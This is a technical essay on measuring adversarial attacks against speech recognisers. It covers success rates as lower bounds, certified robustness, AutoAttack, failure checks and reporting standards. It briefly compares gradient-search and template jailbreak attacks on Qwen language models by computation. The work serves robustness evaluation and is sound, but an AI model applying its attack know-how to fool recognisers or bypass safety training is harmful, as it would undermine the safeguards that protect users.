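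Evaluators can also overstate success by trying many settings on the test recordings and reporting the best result. Suppose 20 versions of an attack would each succeed on 10% of all recordings, and an evaluator tries each on the same 100. If their results were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one version reached 15% or more by luck. Results on the same recordings are usually correlated, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The best version did succeed on the recordings counted, so its result is still a valid lower bound for those 100. To estimate success on other recordings, the evaluator needs to choose the settings on one set and measure success on another.

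The 35.6% in *Hearing the Unspoken* is the highest of twelve results on test recordings, each for a different combination of listening time and delay. The lowest was 11.3% and the average was 21.4%. Some combinations are easier for the attacker, so luck probably explains only part of the spread. But 35.6% is a poor guide to how the attack performs at other delays.

### How much the sample supports

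If an attack succeeds on 12 of 100 randomly chosen recordings, the exact binomial method gives a 95% confidence interval of 6.4% to 20.0% for its success rate on all recordings of that kind. The one-sided 95% lower limit, which is the relevant one for a lower bound, is about 7%. The best attack therefore succeeds on at least 12% of the recordings tested and, with 95% confidence, on at least 7% of similar recordings.

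An attack that fails in all 300 attempts may still have a true success rate above zero. If that rate were $p$, the chance of no successes would be $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so the result rules out rates above 1% with 95% confidence. It doesn't rule out 0.5%, which would give no successes in 300 attempts 22% of the time. At that rate, a service that processes a million recordings a day would be vulnerable to this attack on 5,000 of them. The result also doesn't limit the success rates of other attacks, one of which might succeed every time.

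Very small samples are common because attacks take a long time to compute. Roh and colleagues tested their method with two other codecs, and it succeeded on 7 of 19 recordings (36.8%, 95% interval 16% to 62%) with each. To find how long a phrase they could force, they used three recordings per length. Three successes out of three give a 95% lower confidence bound of only 37% on the success rate. The researchers acknowledge that the sample limits their conclusions.

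All of these intervals assume that the recordings are independent. A hundred recordings from five speakers may hold much less information than a hundred from different speakers, in which case the real interval is wider. More recordings narrow the interval around $s(a)$, but they don't reduce the gap between $s(a)$ and $S^*$.

### Combining attacks

An evaluator who has run several attacks can get a better lower bound by counting the recordings on which at least one attack succeeds. If two attacks each succeed on 40% of recordings, and both succeed on 20%, then at least one succeeds on 60%.

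| | Attack B succeeds | Attack B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A succeeds | 20% | 20% |
| Attack A fails | 20% | 40% |

At least one attack succeeds on $40 + 40 - 20 = 60\%$ of the recordings. Each of those recordings has a damaging change within the limits, so worst-case accuracy is at most 40%. Either attack alone would only have shown that it is at most 60%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting results this way, using the most damaging attack for each recording, although the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined result.

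An attacker reaches 60% only if they can submit both versions or can learn from the target's feedback that the first has failed. An attacker who has one try and can't tell which version will work succeeds 40% of the time, whichever attack they choose. In the notation above, the combined result is always a lower bound on $W$, but it is a lower bound on $S^*$ only if the limits allow a second try or feedback.

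When a system adds random noise, an attack can appear to succeed by chance. If the system failed on each recording 5% of the time by chance, 20 useless attacks would together appear to break 64% of the recordings. The evaluator can avoid this by rerunning each apparent success several times.

### What the bound cannot support

A measured rate of 8% is as consistent with an $S^*$ of 100% as with one of 9%, so it can't support a claim of safety, and we can't infer the size of the gap from it. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared strong attacks on image classifiers. On one model, two attacks gave upper bounds on worst-case accuracy that differed by more than 22 percentage points. Someone who ran only the weaker attack couldn't have known this. There is also no standard correction, because the gaps measured on speech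 systems range from almost zero to nearly 100 percentage points.

Lower bounds are also a poor way to rank systems, as the earlier example of recognisers A and B showed. To conclude that A is safer than B, the evaluator would need evidence that no permitted attack on A can match the success rate already measured on B.

In their 2022 comparison of speech recognisers, Olivier and Raj found that Transformer models were harder to attack than recurrent ones with PGD, but easier with the Carlini-Wagner attack. Carlini-Wagner succeeded on every recording with both Transformer models, at an average SNR of 37 and 40 dB. With the two recurrent models, it succeeded on only 66% and 91% of recordings and needed much louder changes (14 and 23 dB). Olivier and Raj used the same number of steps on every model, 100 for PGD and 5,000 for Carlini-Wagner, but identical settings can come close to the best attack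 on one model and fall far short of it on another. They could not explain the reversal.

Carlini and colleagues consider it useless to report that defence A does better against one attack and defence B against another. They propose comparing the defences by the most damaging attack on each example, which they say makes it possible to choose the stronger one. This is an improvement, but it still compares two lower bounds on attack success. If every attack in the set is poor at finding adversarial examples against one of the defences, that defence will wrongly appear stronger.

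Success rates can show which of two attacks did better on the same target within the same limits, but not that one kind of attack is inherently weaker. At matched SNR, Roh and colleagues' codec attack succeeded on 88% of recordings after Opus compression, compared with 26% for a waveform attack. They describe the waveform attack as the best that a conventional attacker could do with the same preparation. But the codec attack's output is itself a waveform, so an attacker limited only by SNR could submit the same file. The best such attacker would therefore also succeed on at least 88% of recordings. The experiment showed that searching in the codec's representation works better, but it did not establish the highest success rate that waveform attacks can reach.

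### Bounds from the other side

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size, called the radius, can alter a model's answer for a given recording. If the evaluator can certify correct answers on a share $c$ of the recordings at the full budget, then

$$s(a) \le S^* \le W \le 1 - c.$$

If an attack breaks 12% of recordings and certificates cover 70%, the true value of $W$ lies between 12% and 30%. Such evidence could also settle a ranking.

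Certificates usually understate robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certified models, explains that exactly checking a network built from ReLU units, a very common type, is NP-complete, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently for large networks. Practical methods therefore prove robustness over a range that may be smaller than the true one. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compared the certified radius with the smallest successful change that PGD could find, on a task with rotated images of handwritten digits. The change PGD found was on average 3.4 times the certified radius. This average leaves out 18 of 100 images on which PGD found nothing within its search limit, so the full difference was probably larger. The smallest change that really works lies between the two values.

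Most certificates for audio use randomised smoothing. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the recording, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. A small adversarial change shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the vote only slightly. If the winning answer has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$, it stays the same for every change whose size $\|\delta\|_2$ is below

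$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $p = 0.99$, for example, the radius is $2.33\sigma$.

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, applied this to a model that sorts one-second recordings of spoken commands into 12 classes. They obtained correct answers with a non-zero certified radius on about 92% of the recordings, but the radii were small. The median certified change was between 66 and 84 dB below the speech, depending on how much noise they added. A budget of 27 dB below the speech allows changes almost 90 times as large as the largest of these medians.

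The formula shows why the certified changes are so quiet. Park and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per recording. Even if the model labels them all the same way, the 99.9% confidence limit on $p$ is 0.9993, which gives a radius of $3.2\sigma$. A one-second recording has 16,000 samples, so the total size of the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt{16{,}000} \approx 126\sigma$. The largest certified change is therefore 40 times smaller, or 32 dB quieter, than the noise the model has to tolerate. To certify a 27 dB budget this way, the model would have to recognise the command under noise 5 dB louder than the speech, or 15 dB louder for a ten-second recording. The median recording already had the largest radius that 10,000 copies allow, and even a million copies would add less than 3 dB.

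Park and colleagues also warn that two certificates with the same radius may not be equivalent. Each certifies robustness only to changes in whatever the noise was added to, either the waveform or its spectral features. On environmental sounds, adding noise to the features certified 68.4% of recordings and adding it to the waveform certified 65.5%, but these figures don't establish which system better resists an audio attack.

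Full speech recognition is harder still, because the output is a sentence. Olivier and Raj found in 2021 that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts, so no transcript could win a majority vote. They instead proved that if a recogniser with added noise keeps its word error rate below some value $k$ with probability $p > 1/2$, it still does so more than half the time after any change to the recording smaller than $R$. This is weaker than guaranteeing a fixed transcript but would still be useful. However, they reported that computing the guarantee with useful confidence took thousands of runs per recording, which they considered an open problem for large recognisers. Their practical defence combined only 16 noisy copies, and they evaluated it by attacking it.

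Shamsaie and Modarressi report both kinds of bound for a voice agent that listens and speaks at the same time. Their attacker had full access and kept the change below the masking threshold, an estimate of how loud a sound can be before the speech stops hiding it. The attack forced a chosen response in 91.7% of trials on the undefended agent and in 8.3% after training with their defence. The certificate covered 47.0% of decisions at a radius of 0.5, measured in the codec's internal representation. The largest radius it could give, 0.616, is estimated, but not proven, to correspond to a change about 26 dB below the masking threshold, or one-twentieth of the amplitude allowed in the attack.

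The certificate covers none of the tested attacks, and it applies to a version of the agent that combines 1,000 noisy runs, while the 8.3% was measured on the version meant for deployment. For that version at the full budget, the best attack's success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 8.3% to 100%. Shamsaie and Modarressi write that the agent's empirical robustness "far exceeds" the certified floor, but they measured that robustness by the failure of their own attacks, which doesn't establish a minimum level of robustness. Their error margin of 1.7 percentage points covers only the choice of recordings.

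Some guarantees with similar names don't limit an attacker's success rate. In *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026) draw random distortions, or random outputs from a speech generator, and compute an upper bound on the probability that a system for telling real speech from synthetic speech makes a mistake. This bound is useful for ordinary variation, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. If one distortion in 10,000 fools the system, the probability of error is 0.01%, but an attacker who can search for that distortion may succeed every time. The bound therefore can't serve as $1-c$ in the inequality above.

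### Which readings of a low rate survive

In the earlier example, an untuned surrogate with default settings gave an attack success rate of 8%. Because the success criterion already allowed for errors on clean audio and the evaluator tried only one configuration, the result shows that at least 8% of the 100 recordings tested are vulnerable. For similar recordings, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is about 4%.

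The measured success rate doesn't show that the recogniser resists attack. Abdullah and colleagues had other evidence for that claim, including experiments with near-identical surrogates, and the claim has to rest on that evidence. A certificate could in principle prove resistance, but the certificates for speech systems described here cover only budgets far smaller than those attackers use.

The objection that the evaluator stopped too early is partly right. The argument does not show that a better attack exists, and 8% might equal $S^*$. But anyone who cites the result as evidence of safety has to show that the gap between 8% and $S^*$ is small, and an untuned attack does not help to show this.

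The claim that no real attacker behaves this way is about the choice of limits, so the inequality doesn't show that it is wrong. If the evaluator also limits effort, as Apruzzese and colleagues would, $S^*$ falls, and the new limits may rule out the gradient attack. An attack on clean digital files is outside the limits for the phone caller that Abdullah and colleagues describe, so the 8% is not a lower bound for that caller.

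## How to report attack strength

A measured attack success rate can be a valid lower bound and still be far below what the best attack would achieve. Two evaluators might both report 8% success, one after ten minutes with a downloaded attack and the other after ten weeks of trying everything they could think of. Readers can tell those results apart only if the evaluators describe what they did.

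### What to include

Carlini and colleagues say every evaluation should begin with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible to disprove or trivially false. For example, if the threat model doesn't limit how much the audio may change, an attacker can defeat any speech recogniser by swapping in a different recording. Athalye and colleagues say the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query it. Tests of closed speech systems often grant less, which is legitimate, but the report then has to list what the attacker lacked.

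| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| What the attacker knows, and how many queries they may make | The bound doesn't cover attackers with less knowledge or fewer queries |
| The target's version and the test date | A provider can change a closed model without notice, and nobody can then repeat the test |
| Each surrogate, its version and its relation to the target | Changing the surrogate changed one speaker model's loss of accuracy from 0.2 to 58.6 points |
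| How the evaluator chose the settings, on which recordings and after how many trials | A default result, a tuned result and a lucky result can look the same |
| Perturbation budget, SNR and a measure of audio quality | Louder changes usually do more damage, and SNR is a poor guide to what people hear |
| Loss, steps, step size, restarts and stopping rule | The wrong loss gave almost 0% on a model where a better one gave 100% |
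| Computation, including surrogate training and tuning | It shows how hard the evaluator tried and what the attack would cost |
| Success criterion, and the error rates on clean audio and under random noise | Otherwise errors that the system makes anyway may count as successes |
| Number of recordings and speakers, with a confidence interval | A handful of recordings can give almost any rate by chance |
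| File format, and whether the audio passed through a loudspeaker | Compression, echo and background noise can all destroy an attack |

A study of text language models shows why reports need to identify the surrogate precisely. Ehghaghi and colleagues crafted attacks on a surrogate model, and 15% of them succeeded against Qwen3-8B. They name the surrogate as Tulu3-8B-DPO when describing the experiment, but as Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is about a sixteenth of the size, when reporting the results. Readers can't tell whether the surrogate was as large as the target or much smaller, and the two cases would suggest very different things about how much a better surrogate could raise the success rate.

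Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to report the value of every attack setting and how they chose it, because different values can change a success rate by an order of magnitude. An evaluator who tunes only on the surrogate should say so and report how many combinations of settings they tried. Carlini and colleagues also prefer a short table of different attacks, each carefully tuned, to a long table of similar ones.

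A report should include how restarts, which are runs of the attack from different random starting points, are counted. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which at least ten random starting points worked well. If a transfer test uses ten starting points and counts a recording as broken when any of the ten resulting files works, the report should state that the attacker gets ten tries.

Clean errors are harder to handle when a test compares several systems. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores only the inputs that every system gets right before the attack. This would suit spoken commands or speaker identification. It works less well for whole sentences, because several recognisers may rarely all transcribe a long recording perfectly, and the recordings that remain would be the clearest. Reporting each system's rise in WER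 avoids discarding the recordings that some systems get wrong.

The file format can also change the result. Many attack programs store audio as decimal numbers, while most recordings use whole numbers, so saving the audio often means rounding it. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) recommends saving altered images in an ordinary format before testing them, since real attackers have to submit files. The same advice makes sense for audio. Rounding to 16 bits moves a sample by at most half a unit, which is 1.5% of a budget of 0.001 on the scale from −1 to 1. Saving as MP3 changes the audio much more.

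### Three tests of a weak attack

An evaluator can often detect a weak attack without knowing a better one. One sign is that the success rate is still rising when the search ends. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting success against the number of steps, at least for a few inputs, and checking that it levels off. The number of steps an attack needs generally grows with the perturbation budget and shrinks with the step size.

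An attack's number of steps times its step size should be at least twice the budget, so that a sample starting at one edge of the budget can reach the other. The earlier PGD example, with a budget of 45 and a step size of 11, needs at least nine steps. This is only a minimum, and Carlini and colleagues mention a case that needed a million steps.

A transfer attack has two such curves, one for the surrogate and one for the target. The surrogate's curve should level off if the search is working. The target's curve may rise and then fall, as it did when PGD with 100 steps survived Speex compression less often than PGD with 10. An evaluator can publish the target's curve as long as they chose the number of steps for the main result beforehand.

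Success should also approach 100% when the attacker may change the audio without limit. An attacker could make a speech recogniser output a chosen sentence by replacing the recording with one of someone saying it, or fool a speaker recognition system by substituting a recording of the chosen person. For an untargeted attack on a speech recogniser, WER should reach roughly 100%, which is what an empty transcript scores. If the attack falls short of these values on the model used to craft it, the search is failing to find solutions that exist.

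For example, testing with larger budgets would show whether the weak PGD attack by Prescott and colleagues can break an undefended wav2vec 2.0 model at all. The test is harder to interpret on a separate target, because a search without limits might produce noise that only the surrogate transcribes as the chosen sentence. A failure could then mean that the attack depends too heavily on the surrogate.

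White-box access should never give a lower success rate than transfer, because an attacker with the target's weights can still use the transferred audio. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks on each input, since averages can hide cases where only the transfer attack works. For example, if a white-box attack succeeds on 60 recordings and a transfer attack succeeds on 40, including 15 on which the white-box attack failed, then the white-box search missed at least 15 vulnerable recordings.

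Only the owner of a closed system can run this comparison on it. An outside evaluator can run the comparison on a pair of public models, which tests the attack software but gives no information about the closed system.

### AutoAttack

Tuning takes skill, and a developer testing their own defence has little incentive to tune the attack well. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which is meant to remove the need for tuning in image classification. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest successful change, and one uses queries instead of gradients.

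The self-adjusting version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget. At set points in the search, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD often stopped improving after a few steps, so they consider the number of steps a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

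They also replaced the loss in one of the two versions. If a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can be so small that a computer rounds it to zero. A developer could cause this by multiplying all the model's scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. For a correctly classified input with scores $z_1 \ge z_2 \ge z_3$, their loss is

$$-\frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}.$$

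Scores of 10, 8 and 2 give −0.25, and so do scores of 1,000, 800 and 200.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

The step-size rule carries over to speech easily because it needs only a loss and a gradient, and the PGD variant that Nafez and colleagues used on speech recognisers already halves its step size when progress stops. The new loss would work for speaker identification with at least three enrolled speakers, but not for verification, which has only one score. Whisper produces a set of scores for each token, so an evaluator could average the loss over tokens. The loss is harder to apply to CTC because many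 frame-by-frame outputs give the same transcript. The query attack was designed for images and would need to be adapted to waveforms.

AutoAttack can understate how well attacks transfer. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) points out that it returns the original input when it finds no successful change. If it fails on the surrogate for 40 of 100 recordings, the evaluator will play 40 unaltered recordings to the target and count nearly all of them as failed attacks, although the discarded changes might have fooled the target. An evaluator who uses AutoAttack for transfer should save the highest-loss version of each recording, whether or not it fooled the surrogate.

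### Checking the search for known failures

Pintor and colleagues found a related error in the PGD code of four popular libraries: CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks. The code returned the audio or image from the last step, even when that version failed and an earlier one had succeeded. A report should therefore name the library version as well as the attack. The error is one of six failures Pintor and colleagues propose to detect automatically.

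| Failure | When the check reports it | Equivalent in speech |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | A neural codec's choice of codebook entry |
| Unstable loss | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by at least 10% on average | A defence that adds random noise |
| Lost success | The search finds a successful change but returns a later, unsuccessful one | The same error in an audio attack |
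| Unfinished search | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss comes in the last 10 steps | No change needed |
| Failed transfer | The attack works on the surrogate but not on the target | Any unsuccessful transfer, including attacks that ignore a defence |
| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even when it may change the input freely | A search that leads to rejection of the voice |

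For example, if the loss rises from 2 to 10 over the whole search and by 0.4 in the last ten steps, those steps' share of the rise is $0.4/8 = 5\%$, so the search should continue.

They tested the checks on image defences with known weaknesses. One team had evaluated its defence with only 10 steps of PGD, which left the classifier 48% accurate. The unfinished-search check detected a problem, and 100 steps reduced accuracy to zero. Another defence could reject suspicious images, and the attack sometimes got stuck on images that it rejected, much as the cross-entropy attack on ECAPA led to rejected voices. More steps, a standard gradient step and a loss that avoided rejection cut accuracy from 75% to 3%.

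There is less evidence for speech. Pintor and colleagues trained a small model to recognise the words "up", "down", "left" and "right", then attacked it through its spectrograms. They used the checks unchanged and found no problems, and the attack reduced accuracy from 99% to zero. This shows that the checks don't raise false alarms on a successful audio attack, but not that they would catch an unsuccessful one, which is the main reason for using them.

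In a transfer evaluation, the failed-transfer check flags every recording that fools the surrogate but not the target, so a flag here doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake. The number of flags is still useful for deciding what to change. If the attack succeeds on 95 recordings with the surrogate and 8 with the target, a longer search may not help much, and the evaluator should try other surrogates. If it succeeds on only 12 with the surrogate, the evaluator should improve the search first.

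Pintor and colleagues warn that passing all six checks doesn't rule out a stronger attack. The checks detect only known failures, and they can't identify a better type of change, such as the altered speech features in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*.

### Comparing transfer attacks fairly

Researchers who propose transfer attacks often compare them with weak or outdated ones. Two image benchmarks were designed to correct this by running many attacks in one framework. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) introduced TA-Bench, which covers more than 30 attacks and examines the choice of surrogate and target. Wang, Ge and colleagues reviewed more than 100 attacks and tested most of them with the same images, budget and number of steps.

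The table shows six of their untargeted attacks, all crafted on a ResNet-50 classifier. I-FGSM is PGD without a random start, and MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM are described in the previous sections. The published averages include the surrogate, so the last column gives averages recalculated over the other 12 models and defences.

| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Success on a vision transformer | Average on the 12 targets |
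|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| AI-FGTM, newer than VMI-FGSM | 99.7% | 13.2% | 31.0% |
| MEF, the best of its type | 99.3% | 68.4% | 75.7% |

Five of the attacks perform almost equally well on the surrogate, but their average success on other models ranges from 21.7% to 75.7%. AI-FGTM did worse than the older VMI-FGSM, and Wang, Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier papers made unfair comparisons.

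Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to confirm that an attack with many steps beats an attack with one. Evaluators should run this standard check on the model they used to craft the attack, because an attack can fail it on other models even when its search is working. In the table, I-FGSM easily beats FGSM on the surrogate but does worse on the targets, because the changes it finds depend too much on the surrogate.

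Using the same settings for every attack doesn't make the comparison completely fair. Ten steps may be enough for one attack and too few for another. Some attacks also compute many gradients per step, so attacks with the same number of steps can differ greatly in computation. Wang, Ge and colleagues ask researchers to report this computation in future studies. They also advise comparing attacks of the same type, since an evaluator can often combine attacks of different types.

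Their benchmark's budget allows each pixel to change by up to 16 units on a scale of 255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that untargeted success at this level may come from general damage to the image, and they recommend a budget of 4 as the main test. Such damage may have affected the benchmark's own results. One adversarially trained target misclassified about 40% of the images under each of FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, and the results tables don't list its errors on the original images. In speech, testing with random noise at the same SNR would help separate general damage from the effect of the attack.

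Wang, Zheng and colleagues also report both white-box and transfer success, and divide transfer success by white-box success on the same target. This helps distinguish a poor surrogate from a target that is hard to attack even with full access. The same calculation works with rises in WER. In the TransferBreaker experiments, the attack using the untuned surrogate raised WER by about 9 percentage points over the clean rate and the white-box attack raised it by 41, a ratio of about 22%. A weak white-box attack inflates the ratio, which can make the surrogate look better than it is.

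### Success against effort

A single success rate describes an attack at only one level of effort, so Ehghaghi and colleagues plot success against computation. They count floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs, because the count doesn't depend on the speed of the hardware. One way to summarize the curve is to report the amount of computation at which half the attacks have succeeded.

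The table compares two attacks on a small and a larger version of Qwen2.5. One attack uses gradients to search for text to add to a request, and the other rewrites the request with ready-made templates. The last column is in trillions of operations.

| Model | Attack | Success within 10 steps | Computation for 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Gradient search | 99% | 20.0 |
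| 0.5 billion parameters | Templates | 99% | 8.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | Gradient search | 73% | 399.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | Templates | 94% | 22.8 |

The gradient search took 20 times as much effort on the larger model as on the smaller one, but the template attack took only 2.8 times as much. A developer who tested only the gradient search would greatly overestimate the effort needed to break the larger model, because an attacker can choose the easier method.

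Two systems' curves can also cross. When an attack used another language model to rewrite requests, Qwen3-4B resisted better than its safety-trained version at low levels of computation but worse at higher levels. A test at one fixed level could therefore have ranked either system first.

For speech, let $s(e)$ be the highest success rate the evaluator found with effort of at most $e$ per recording. Someone who wants the worst case can look at the right-hand end of the curve of $s(e)$, where extra effort no longer helps. Someone concerned about a particular attacker can look at the effort that attacker would plausibly spend. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to settle the dispute over which attackers are realistic before running the test. Both values are still lower bounds, because a better method might succeed more often with the same effort.

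Chen and colleagues measured two points on such a curve by running a standard and a tuned attack against feature compression. The compute counted for the tuned attack excludes the model calls used to find its settings.

Some costs occur only once. If preparing the surrogate and tuning the attack cost $F$, and each of $n$ recordings then costs $c$, the average effort per recording is

$$e = \frac{F}{n} + c.$$

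A surrogate that copies the TransferBreaker defence takes about 21 hours to train. Spread over 1,000 recordings, that is about 76 seconds each, but an attacker who needs only one recording still has to spend the full 21 hours. A report should therefore list one-time work separately from work repeated for each recording. It should also list queries and staff time, since a count of operations includes neither.

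Athalye and colleagues argue that extra computation is not protection, so a defence that raises the time needed for an attack from one second to ten has not made the model more robust. The curve is compatible with this view, because two systems whose curves reach the same height are equally robust against an attacker with unlimited time. The difference in attack time matters only if it is large enough to deter someone, which nine seconds would not be.

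A flat curve can also be falsely reassuring. When Ehghaghi and colleagues transferred attacks to Qwen3-8B, success levelled off at 15%, and they concluded that more computation would not help. Their search had at most ten steps, so a much longer one might still have found better attacks. A different surrogate would also have produced a different curve.

### Official guidance

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference on attacks against AI systems. It sets out a taxonomy and glossary meant to give other standards and future practice guides a common language. The OECD's entry on *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), updated in May 2026, lists the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge among the topics it covers. Carlini and colleagues ask for the same three parts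 in a threat model.

Evaluators can use the NIST terms to describe the attacker. These terms don't define a test procedure, so evaluators still have to choose and justify the surrogate, the settings and the number of recordings.

### A worked example

This example is invented. A company tests its closed speech recogniser, here called X, with an untuned surrogate and default settings, and announces:

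> Recogniser X withstands 92% of adversarial attacks.

A fuller report of the same test would start with a table.

| Item | What the evaluator did |
|---|---|
| Target | Recogniser X, version 3.1, tested on 2 March |
| Attacker's knowledge | No weights, no training data and no queries while crafting the audio |
| Surrogate | One public Whisper model, used as downloaded; the evaluator did not know how closely it was related to X |
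| Attack | Untargeted PGD with cross-entropy loss, 10 steps of a quarter of the budget, no restarts |
| Choice of settings | Library defaults; one configuration |
| Budget and quality | SNR of at least 27 dB; automatic quality score of 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the originals |
| Computation | 10 gradient computations per recording, about 10 minutes in total on one graphics card |
| Delivery | 16-bit WAV files uploaded directly, with no loudspeaker or microphone |
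| Success criterion | WER at least 50 percentage points above the WER on the same clean recording |
| Controls | Average clean WER of 6%; no successes with random noise at the same SNR |
| Result on the surrogate | 61 of 100 recordings after 10 steps, 74 after 20 |
| Result on X | 8 of 100 recordings, each from a different speaker; 95% interval 3.5% to 15.2% |

The accompanying paragraph could read:

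> Our attack succeeded on 8 of 100 recordings. The best attack within the same limits on knowledge, queries and loudness would succeed on at least 8 of them and, with 95% confidence, on at least 4% of similar recordings. We don't know how much higher the best attack's success rate would be. Doubling the number of steps still raised success on the surrogate, so our search had not finished, and we did not test the 20-step audio on X. We also did not try other surrogates, losses or restarts, train a surrogate to resemble X, or attack X with access to its weights. The result shows that X has a weakness, but not that X would resist better attacks on the other 92 recordings or that it is safer than a recogniser with a higher measured rate. We did not play the audio through a loudspeaker, so the 8% is not a lower bound for attackers who have to do so.
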